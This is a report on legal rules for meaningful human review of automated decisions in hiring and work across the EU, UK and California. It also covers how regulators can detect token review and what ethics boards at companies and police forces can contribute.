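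These duties don't depend on who makes the final decision. A hiring manager who reads every application needs training and authority just as much as one who watches a queue of automatic rejections. The Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. In other cases, the employer can either have a person approve each rejection or have someone supervise the tool and stop it if necessary. This fits Baum and Laux's argument that requiring human approval does not necessarily protect people better than giving someone the power to stop the system.

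The Act is weaker on ensuring that oversight works. The developer has to make good oversight possible, and the employer has to choose suitable people, but neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could meet much of the wording by giving a trained hiring manager full authority but only 15 seconds for each application, though it would have difficulty explaining how it had given her the necessary support. The duty concerning automation bias is also modest, since a warning made no measurable difference in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

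The AI Act also has an exemption that can depend on a person's role. Under Article 6, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. This could tempt developers to understate what their tools do. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which include tools that score applicants on how well they are likely to do the job.

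These obligations were due to start in August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the new dates have been in force since July. The Act as first adopted also exempts most systems already on the market when the rules begin, until their design changes significantly.

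National market surveillance authorities will enforce Articles 14 and 26 in most sectors. They can fine a developer or deployer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Until the new dates, Article 26 does not require an employer in the EU to give its hiring manager any training or authority, and Article 22 is the main EU rule on her role.

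### California defines a reviewer

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology that apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover larger businesses, and those that trade heavily in personal data, when they use technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions about work, pay, lending, housing, education or health care. A technology substantially replaces a person's decision if the business uses its output without human involvement. As with Article 22, the rules do not apply if a company has a real reviewer.

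California's rules define a reviewer more precisely than Article 22 does. She must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. She must also review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A hiring manager who sees only a red label fails this test because she has not analysed the application. The definition doesn't mention time, but it would be hard to argue that anyone can analyse an application in a few seconds.

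Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially facilitated a person's decision. The agency cut this wording in 2025, which removed much decision support from the rules. Under the narrower scope, a business benefits more from being able to say that a person was involved.

A business without a qualifying reviewer must give notice before it uses the technology, provide information about a decision on request and usually let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. An employer also doesn't have to offer one for a hiring tool that it uses only to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The privacy agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules.

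### SB 947 and the need for other evidence

California has gone further for people who already have work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers discipline, dismissal and "deactivation", which usually means shutting a gig worker out of an app. It doesn't cover decisions to reject job applicants.

Under California's SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must arrange human review, notify the worker and provide access to data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The employer must also corroborate the system's output with other information. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 947*, barred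 employers from using output that they could not corroborate, or that the reviewer found inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

Suppose a warehouse's software flags a worker as a likely thief. Under a duty to corroborate, a manager must find other evidence about what this worker did, such as a stock count, camera footage or a colleague's account. Reviewing the same score and agreeing with it isn't enough.

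A token reviewer is less useful to an employer under SB 947 than under Article 22. If a manager clicks to confirm a dismissal without considering anything else, the employer is still relying on the system and keeps its duties. But the employer can argue that it didn't rely primarily on the system because the output was one minor factor among several. Disputes are likely to shift from whether a person took part to how much weight the output carried. "Primarily" may be as hard to measure as "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA case.

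The California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for the state Senate, names the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's sponsor and describes enforcement by the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor, with penalties and civil actions. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it the first such law in the United States.

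Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) recounts that Governor Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025. He objected that it would have required businesses to give notice of even harmless tools, without addressing particular kinds of misuse. One version of SB 7, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have banned employers from relying primarily on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. SB 947 allows this, subject to review and corroboration.

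Employers objected to SB 947 as well. The California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)* lists the association as opposing the bill through a coalition, and describes the duty to corroborate as a requirement to conduct an independent investigation. CDF Labor Law pointed out that the obligations would add to existing regulations.

The extra work is easy to justify when someone may lose their job. An employer that can find no other evidence of wrongdoing has a weak case for dismissal, even if its software gives a high-confidence result. The objection is stronger in minor matters. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is repeatedly late, and a human resources manager checks the data before issuing a warning. If SB 947 applied to a similar system and the employer relied primarily on it, the manager might have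 to look for further proof of lateness even though the clock data was already the best evidence available.

### Platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to people who get work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. Its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed people as well as employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, and any other decision that would cause them equivalent harm. This requirement applies even where one of the three grounds in Article 22 of the GDPR would let the platform automate the decision.

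Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems effectively. These staff need competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal and discipline for using that authority. This matters to a manager who keeps reversing suspensions recommended by the company's software, because her employer may blame her. The AI Act requires deployers to support their overseers but does not expressly protect overseers in this way.

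A platform must evaluate at least every two years how its automated decisions affect individuals, including their working conditions and equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps such as changing the system or stopping its use.

An EU directive takes effect through national legislation, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass theirs. A rider in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In countries that have passed the legislation, data protection authorities enforce the parts on automated management.

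### The laws compared

| Law and starting date | Trigger | Main duty | What the reviewer needs | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, since May 2018 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Have a contract, law or explicit consent as the ground; generally offer human intervention and a challenge | Authority and competence to change the decision, and the relevant data (guidelines) | National data protection authorities |
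| UK Articles 22A–22D, since February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Inform people; let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Authority, training and real influence before the decision applies (draft guidance) | ICO |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Supply or use of a high-risk system | Developer makes effective oversight possible; deployer assigns suitable people | Competence, training, authority and support; the ability to disregard, reverse or stop | Mainly national market surveillance authorities |
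| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | A significant decision without qualifying human involvement | Give notice and information; usually offer an opt-out or a human appeal | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of all relevant information, authority to change the decision | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| California SB 947, from July 2027 | Relying solely or primarily on a system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate | No sole reliance; with primary reliance, review, corroboration, notice and data access | Other information against which to check the output | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
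| Platform Work Directive, national laws due December 2026 | Automated monitoring or decisions in platform work | A human decides on suspension and termination; the platform evaluates its systems every two years | Competence, training, authority to override, protection from dismissal | National data protection authorities |

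## How can regulators tell real review from token review?

Most of these laws depend on what a reviewer does between seeing a tool's output and recording a decision. Regulators investigate months later, often with little more than the employer's own account of its process, and have to work out whether the hiring manager considered the applications or only confirmed the tool's labels.

### The ICO's recruitment inquiry

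Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tried to tell real review from token review in hiring. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, it spoke to employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and published its findings on more than 30 of them in March 2026. The section on reviewers, *Meaningful human involvement*, reports that most of these employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using them to make solely automated decisions.

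The tools typically gave each candidate a "fit" score, based on written applications or skills tests and on weights the recruiter had set for traits such as adaptability. Employers told hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually choose which candidates would go forward. The employers argued that this made human involvement meaningful. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers at all.

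One of the ICO's case studies nearly matches the hiring example used here. A manager can see each candidate's red, amber or green score and a copy of their answers, and he has been trained to review all the scores. He starts with the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. This manager has nearly everything a reviewer needs, including the answers, the training and the power to choose, so an inspector who read only the employer's policies would probably count his review as real.

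The case also shows that a single hiring round can contain both real and token review. A manager weighs up the answers of the person who gets the job, while someone else in the same round may be rejected with only a click. An employer that wants to impress a regulator can truthfully produce a detailed file on everyone it hired, so the inspector has to ask for the records of rejected applicants.

The ICO said employers can either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the tool decides and apply the legal safeguards. It also told developers to review how they design and market their tools.

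Thirty-odd employers are too few to show how common the problem is. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports much lower official figures, with 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, saying they used automated decision-making in 2024. It suggests that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement, and notes that organisations often classify their systems as "decision support". But most employers in the recruitment inquiry had wrongly given their own tools that label. The assessment also reports that 84 per cent of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, but this could include checks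 as cursory as those of the manager who glances at red candidates.

### Five criteria and a rule about timing

In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO lists what a person should do or have for their involvement to be meaningful:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
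- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive. The reviewer should meet the criteria for every decision about a person, and the employer should record how the reviewer was involved.

Occasional spot checks therefore don't count. If the hiring manager carefully reads 60 of the 1,200 red applications, the other 1,140 people have still had no human involvement in their decisions. Because the law applies to each decision, it could encourage less useful review. Reading 60 applications for two minutes each takes two hours and might reveal that the tool mishandles foreign qualifications. Glancing at all 1,200 for 15 seconds each takes five hours and probably reveals nothing, though it looks more like compliance. An employer that prefers to sample can do so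 honestly by admitting that the tool makes the decisions, offering applicants the safeguards, and using the sample to check the tool.

The ICO requires the reviewer to act before the decision applies to anyone. This is the easiest of its requirements to enforce, because an inspector only has to compare two timestamps.

The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. The ICO consulted on it until 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is also forthcoming, and it would carry more weight because the ICO takes such a code into account when it enforces the law. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May oblige the ICO to prepare the code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo,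 2026) reports that evidence on AI agents will feed into it, and the ICO was still collecting that evidence in November. On 30 September, a new body with the same powers, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

### The Dutch questions

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, pays more attention to the reviewer's working conditions. Its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from March, consists largely of questions for organisations, grouped under people, technology, process and governance. The questions include how many cases a reviewer assesses each day, whether she could make the decision without the algorithm, and whether she faces negative consequences when she goes against it. The authority published its finished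 guidance that July and announced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

Several of its examples describe reviewers who have formal authority but can't use it. A manager receives an automated alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to correct it. In Poland, public employment service staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment. A handbook said that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer had told some of them that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to explain themselves.

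The British ICO's criteria lead to a yes or no for each decision, which a regulator needs before it can find a breach. The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no threshold for passing and insists that its document is not a checklist, but its questions are more useful for finding out why a review has failed. It also cautions that focusing on the reviewer can hide a bigger problem, such as a decision that is unethical however carefully somebody checks it.

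The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions rather than companies, published a sceptical briefing on human oversight of automated decisions in September 2025. It examines common assumptions, such as that a person monitoring a system will notice when it goes wrong and be able to step in, and warns that oversight built on them can give false reassurance. For inspectors, the briefing is useful mainly as a reason to check more than who is formally responsible for oversight.

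### What the logs can show

Review software usually records when a reviewer opened and decided each case. Average review times are misleading here. The hiring manager's average is 29 seconds, for example, but most applications get 15. The inspector should look only at the times for red applications.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks there is no ideal length of time for a review, because it depends on the decision, but suggests going through the process with reviewers to see how long they need. If a competent recruiter needs at least 90 seconds for a typical red application, and the log shows that the manager decided half of them in under ten seconds, she did not read those applications. A long review time doesn't prove that she read an application, since she may have left it open while away from her desk.

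The override rate is also better at exposing bad review than at confirming good review. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and reviewers change 1 per cent of its outputs. In 1,000 cases the tool makes 50 errors and the reviewers make ten changes. Even if every change is right, they have corrected ten of the 50 errors, or a fifth. If r is the override rate, e the tool's error rate and d the share of errors that reviewers catch, then

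d ≤ r/e

The employer knows the override rate, r, from its logs but may not know the tool's error rate, e. To estimate it, the inspector can have experienced recruiters re-read a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's labels. If they find that the tool was wrong about ten out of 200, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 9 per cent. If reviewers override 1 per cent of the tool's decisions, they catch at most 11 to 37 per cent of its errors, depending on the true error rate. Even at the upper end of that range they miss well over half, so the inspector may not need a more precise estimate.

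A single override rate for the whole process can hide the failure that the ICO described. Suppose the hiring manager changes 60 of the tool's 2,000 labels, a rate of 3 per cent, which looks healthy. If 58 of those changes promote amber applicants and only two promote red ones, her override rate for the 1,200 red applications is one in 600. If the tool was wrong about 5 per cent of the reds, or 60 people, she corrected at most two of those errors.

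### What the logs leave out

An inspector also needs to know what information was available to the reviewer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags for clocking in late. A manager can see that he had a dentist's appointment that day if she has access to more than the clock data. The inspector can sit at the reviewer's screen, take a few cases in which the score leaves out the decisive fact, and check whether she can find that fact and how many clicks it takes.

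Reviewers' authority to override the tool is harder to observe on a screen, and the best evidence of it is what happened after they used it. An inspector can trace the last 20 overrides to check whether the applicant got an interview, whether anyone asked the manager to justify her decision, and whether colleagues who agreed with the tool were asked to do the same. The inspector should also collect targets and bonus schemes. In another of the Dutch examples, a company that assesses claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. That instruction would not appear in any log, but a reviewer might mention it in a private interview.

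Written reasons help show that a review was real if they contain something that only a reader of the application would know, such as "Forklift licence expired in March, no renewal mentioned", rather than a phrase like "Does not meet requirements", which fits any rejection. Specific reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be, because a language model can now produce a plausible one for each of 1,200 rejections in minutes. The inspector can still show the manager a few applications, without her notes, and ask her to talk through them. She won't remember most of them, but if she has been reviewing applications properly, she should be able to assess these again.

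These checks all concern whether the manager could have reviewed the applications. The inspector can find out how far the tool shapes her judgement by hiding its labels. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having reviewers decide some cases before the algorithm gives its output, then comparing the two. Suppose the inspector randomly splits 400 applications into two groups, one with labels and one without, and the manager's decisions match the tool's 99 per cent of the time with labels and 80 per cent without. Seeing the label then changes her decision in roughly one case in five. Some of that may be reasonable, because the label carries information and she may be right to defer to it when she is unsure. But the employer could hardly still describe the tool as one factor among many.

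This comparison measures the tool's influence without anyone having to decide who deserved an interview, which is useful because people often disagree about that in hiring.

### Planting errors

When a case has a right answer, an inspector can test the review directly by slipping wrong outputs into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping and suggests that organisations do it regularly. In the hiring example, the inspector might write applications that plainly meet every requirement and have the system mark them red. The test cases should be fictional or long closed, so that no real person loses an interview if the manager misses an error.

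Suppose the manager catches 20 of 50 errors. Her measured catch rate is 40 per cent, but luck could have raised or lowered it. The 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 28 to 54 per cent. That is precise enough to reject an employer's claim that its reviewers catch nearly everything, but not to distinguish a manager who catches a third of the errors from one who catches half. If she catches 80 of 200, the interval narrows to between 33 and 47 per cent, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases.

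The inspector must also include correct outputs in the test, or a manager who overturned every red label would get full marks. If a tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its errors will introduce as many errors as she removes if she also overturns about 2.1 per cent of the correct outputs. To be reasonably confident that she stays below that limit, the inspector would need to see her review about 140 correct outputs without overturning any. If she overturns even one, the test has to be longer.

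A test that plants errors among a reviewer's cases should be long. Planting 50 errors at the tool's normal error rate takes 1,000 cases, and a shorter test with more frequent errors would probably make the reviewer more watchful than usual. It is better to spread the planted cases over several weeks of real work, but this requires the employer's cooperation, so the employer will know about the test.

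### How employers can game the measures

An employer that knows what the inspector will measure can improve each figure without improving the review.

| Measure | How to game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Disable the "confirm" button for the first 60 seconds | See whether the reviewer opened the application and how far she scrolled |
| Override rate | Set a quota, which reviewers fill with borderline ambers | Split the rate by score band and re-read a sample of the changes |
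| Access to other evidence | Put every document behind a link that nobody has time to open | Count how often reviewers opened it |
| Authority and penalties | Adopt a policy that promises freedom to disagree | Follow past overrides to their outcome and interview reviewers in private |
| Records | Supply stock reasons, or have a language model write them | Ask the reviewer to explain some cases without her notes |
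| Test cases | Plant obvious errors, or warn the reviewers | Have an outsider choose the cases and the dates |

An employer can easily use any one of these tricks, but using them all takes most of the work of a real review. The employer has to produce plausible review times, overrides in the right places, document views, and reasons that its managers can defend in person. Inspectors should therefore use several measures at once and avoid announcing a target for any of them. If they published a minimum of 60 seconds per case, employers would mostly respond by making reviews last just over 60 seconds.

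Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring reviewers can discourage them from openly questioning an algorithm, as it did in the Polish employment service. A manager who knows her overrides are logged may decide that it is safer to agree with the algorithm. Employers can reduce this pressure by promising to keep the results out of her appraisal, though she may not believe them.

### What regulators have punished

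Regulators don't always have to prove that a reviewer was inattentive. Under the GDPR and its British counterpart, the organisation must be able to show that it complies, and a lack of evidence counts against it. The Dutch data protection authority took this line with the country's tax administration, which used automated tools to select people for checks. One of its concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax administration had been unable to demonstrate it. In an August 2025 letter, the authority set out conditions for such selection, including that a person flagged as a risk should face significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

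Two well-known actions against companies involved easier facts. Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the delivery company that runs Glovo's Italian business, €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho's algorithms scored riders and decided who got first choice of shifts, and the company had not given riders a proper way to obtain human intervention or contest the results. The authority opened another investigation after a rider died in a road accident in 2022 and the company's system automatically messaged him that it had deactivated his account for breaking the rules. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million in a case covering more than 35,000 riders. It again found fault with how the company handled automated decisions. The 2021 fine and order had evidently not been enough, so regulators have reason to go back and test whether a company has changed.

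Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit records, and when they asked why, the company did not explain the decisions adequately. The authority reduced the fine because the company cooperated.

Foodinho lacked the required safeguards, and the Hamburg company failed to explain refusals that everyone agreed were automatic, so neither outcome depended on how carefully a reviewer had read a file. A company that adds a nominal reviewer to the same software is harder to catch. A Dutch appeal court did find that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic, but drivers had brought that case, not a regulator. If regulators mostly pursue employers that openly automate, they give other employers a reason to hire reviewers who simply approve the software's decisions.

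### Who has the time to look?

Inspecting one employer properly takes about a week of labor before any legal work begins. Two recruiters who each re-read 100 rejected applications at ten minutes apiece need 33 hours in total, and the inspector still has to go through logs and interview managers.

In Britain, this work could fall to many regulators. At least 13 have responsibilities that touch on AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. For example, a token review that hides discrimination could concern both the ICO, because it involves personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), because employers must obey equality law.

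Three of these regulators gave evidence in February 2026 to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said the commission's budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. She said this amounted to a 35 per cent cut and expected only a small increase in the coming year. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but it doesn't oversee recruitment. William Malcolm of the ICO said his office could always do more with more money but had to concentrate on where it could have the most impact.

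Malcolm also mentioned new powers to compel witnesses and require technical reports. These could matter more than a modest budget increase. A regulator that can make a company produce an expert report on its review process doesn't need to employ the recruiters who re-read the applications. But the regulator must specify the test, because a company that designs its own will plant errors that are easy to spot.

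Regulators short of staff tend to wait for complaints, and Computer Weekly describes much of the current enforcement as reactive. This works badly against token review, because a rejected applicant who has been told that a manager made the decision has no reason to complain about automation. Complaints that are made may also lead nowhere. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO in June of "ignoring" thousands of complaints, compared its new way of sorting them to a "digital bin", and threatened legal action. Random inspections would find cases that never lead to a complaint, and even a few dozen a year would raise the risk of being caught for an employer that now assumes nobody will look.

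### A new regulator?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee found that many regulators deal with some of the harm AI causes but that no single body coordinates them, which leaves gaps where people can't get redress. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations, including a regulator that could pull systems off the market and advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee adds that the rules on automated decisions need strengthening and that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement.

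At the February hearing, the committee member Shami Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, another big industry that can do great good and great damage, and pointed out that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom wondered whether AI was more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments mostly regulate through the sectors that use it. The regulators preferred a body that coordinates them to one that replaces them, and Stephenson thought the government should first fund the existing ones properly. The regulators have an obvious interest in that answer, but it isn't a bad one, because someone who inspects hiring has to understand how hiring works.

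The comparison with medicines fails for token review. A regulator can learn most of what it needs to know about a drug by testing it before anyone sells it. It could also test a screening tool and find that the tool shows its reasons clearly and has a working "keep" button, but an employer could then buy the tool and give its manager two days to review 2,000 applications. Advance approval would still be worthwhile, because it would catch bad tools and badly designed screens. However, whether anyone reviews the output depends on staffing decisions that the employer makes later and can change in any week. A new regulator would therefore need to be able to inspect workplaces as well as products.

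The committee also argues that the law puts too much responsibility on deployers and too little on the developers who shape the systems. Responsibility for token review is divided, because only the employer can give the manager more hours, but the developer decides what she sees first and what the software logs. If the law required developers to keep records of viewing times, documents opened and overrides by score band in a form that an inspector could read, each inspection would be much cheaper.

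The government had two months, until 14 November 2026, to respond to the committee. It had published no response when campaign groups and academics complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) noted that the AI legislation an earlier government promised in July 2024 had not appeared by November either.

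## What can ethicists contribute?

An inspector can find out whether a hiring manager reads the applications that a screening tool marks red. But the law largely leaves the employer to decide whether to use such a tool at all, and how many hours of reading a fairer shortlist is worth. Companies, police forces and governments sometimes ask ethicists to help with questions like these. The term here includes lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists as well as philosophers.

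An ethicist may identify decisions that a company should not hand to software. She might accept that the hiring tool can check for a forklift licence but argue that a person should decide what a ten-year-old conviction means for an applicant, because somebody ought to answer for that judgement. She may also review a proposed use before it starts, or advise the people who write the rules, as the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the European Commission. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the group's November 2026 advice from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, deals with safety, security and human agency. Much of an ethicist's work, though, is finding value judgements that look like technical settings.

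### The price of a cut-off

Suppose the hiring tool scores all 2,000 applications from 0 to 100. The employer rejects everyone below a cut-off, and the hiring manager spends two minutes reading each of the rest. Experienced recruiters have re-read samples of applications at every score, so the employer can estimate how many suitable applicants it would lose at each cut-off. The numbers are invented.

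| Cut-off | Applications rejected | Suitable applicants among them | Manager's reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,200 | 60 | 27 hours |
| 50 | 900 | 27 | 37 hours |
| 40 | 600 | 9 | 47 hours |
| 30 | 300 | 2 | 57 hours |

If the cut-off is lowered from 60 to 50, the manager spends ten more hours reading and reaches 33 more suitable applicants, which is about 18 minutes for each. Lowering it to 40 takes another ten hours but reaches only 18 more, at 33 minutes each. Lowering it to 30 reaches the last seven and takes 86 minutes for each.

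An engineer can produce this table, but it doesn't determine which row to choose. An employer that stops at 50 is treating a suitable applicant's chance as worth at least 18 but less than 33 minutes of a manager's time. The employer may never have thought of the cut-off as a trade-off between the two, and an ethicist can point this out. She can also explain that the employer saves the time while the applicants bear the rejections, and ask who the 27 people are. If 20 of them have foreign qualifications, there is a problem that the average doesn't show, and lowering the cut-off might not be the best way to fix it.

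An ethicist has no special authority to decide that 33 minutes is too much. She can argue for an answer, but other ethicists may disagree, and someone accountable for the tool should make the choice. She contributes by making sure that this person knows there is a choice.

These choices are easy to miss. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes a public-sector example, a West Midlands Police model that forecasts whether an offender will move on to high-harm crime within two years. The force set the cut-off at 0.6, and its data scientists cared most about not flagging people wrongly. In tests covering September 2021 to April 2022, the model flagged 75 per cent of the people who moved on to such crime and correctly left unflagged 93 per cent of those who did not. Even so, only 38 per cent of the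 people it flagged moved on to high-harm crime.

These figures are consistent if about 5 per cent of the offenders moved on to high-harm crime. Out of 1,000 offenders, the model would flag about 41 of the 54 who did and 66 of the 946 who didn't. Readers will probably think the tool is careful with people if they see only the 93 per cent, but not if they see only the 38 per cent. In 2019 the force's ethics committee praised the focus on avoiding wrongful flags, but its minutes record no comment when the share of flags that were correct later fell. An ethicist who can't follow the statistics, and has no colleague who can, may overlook the judgement she is there to find.

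### Employees, boards and committees

How much ethicists can change also depends on who appoints them and what they are allowed to see. They may be employees, members of an outside board that a company appoints, or members of a public committee. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares internal and external boards at companies that develop AI. *West Midlands Police’s Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2019) sets out a public committee's original powers in detail, though the force and the elected commissioner who oversees it have since updated them.

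| Position | Information | Publication | Veto | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Internal documents and colleagues | What the company permits | None, unless management grants one | The employer |
| Company-appointed external board | What the company shares, sometimes including unreleased products | Depends on the agreement; Axon's board published reports | Usually none | Depends on the agreement; the company may be able to close the board |
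| West Midlands committee (2019 terms) | Briefing papers and questions to the data scientists; the chief constable can withhold very sensitive projects | Papers, minutes and advice, except what the force and commissioner keep confidential | None, but they ordinarily give reasons for not following advice | The commissioner and chief constable jointly, with written reasons |

Ethicists employed by a company usually know the most, because they can ask colleagues and understand how the company works. They are also the most exposed if they recommend something unwelcome, and they may not stay long. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026 after less than a year (The Irish Times, *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026).

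In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, and said they feared that its communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

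Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could hear concerns from a company's own employees. If an engineer finds a serious flaw and her manager threatens to fire her for mentioning it, she could report it to the board, which could raise it with the company's directors and advise her on getting legal help. This works only if staff trust the board and at least one member knows how to handle such cases. Schuett and colleagues find the idea promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

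### Google's nine days and Axon's three years

Google announced an external council on AI in March 2019 in a blog post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council had eight members, including a philosopher, a privacy researcher and the president of a conservative think tank, and Google planned four meetings and a published summary. Time reported that within a week, one person had declined the invitation and Google employees had petitioned against another. Nine days after the announcement, Google added a note to the post saying that it was "going back to the drawing board". The employees had more influence on the council's fate than its members did, despite having no formal say over it.

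Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, listened to its ethics board for longer. In 2019 the board's first report found facial recognition too unreliable for body cameras, and the company left it out. Board members also said they had persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The board officially met only twice a year, but its members could see which products the company was considering and tell the public about them.

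The board then spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use a drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put such drones in schools. The board had never considered that use, according to The Markup's *Axon’s ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023). MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Smith argued the idea could save lives and belonged in the public debate about school safety.

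Nine members resigned four days after the announcement. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had always known they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this time it had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon paused the project the same day. The resignations achieved what the vote had not, but members can resign only once. Axon later set up another council, which, according to Schuett and colleagues, gives feedback on a limited number of products.

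Axon followed the advice on facial recognition for about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Around 50 officers wore the cameras but did not see any matches during their shifts. Smith called the test "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. Barry Friedman, who once chaired the board, wanted Axon to publish the evaluations behind that claim. He supported a pilot in principle but objected that this one lacked transparency and accountability.

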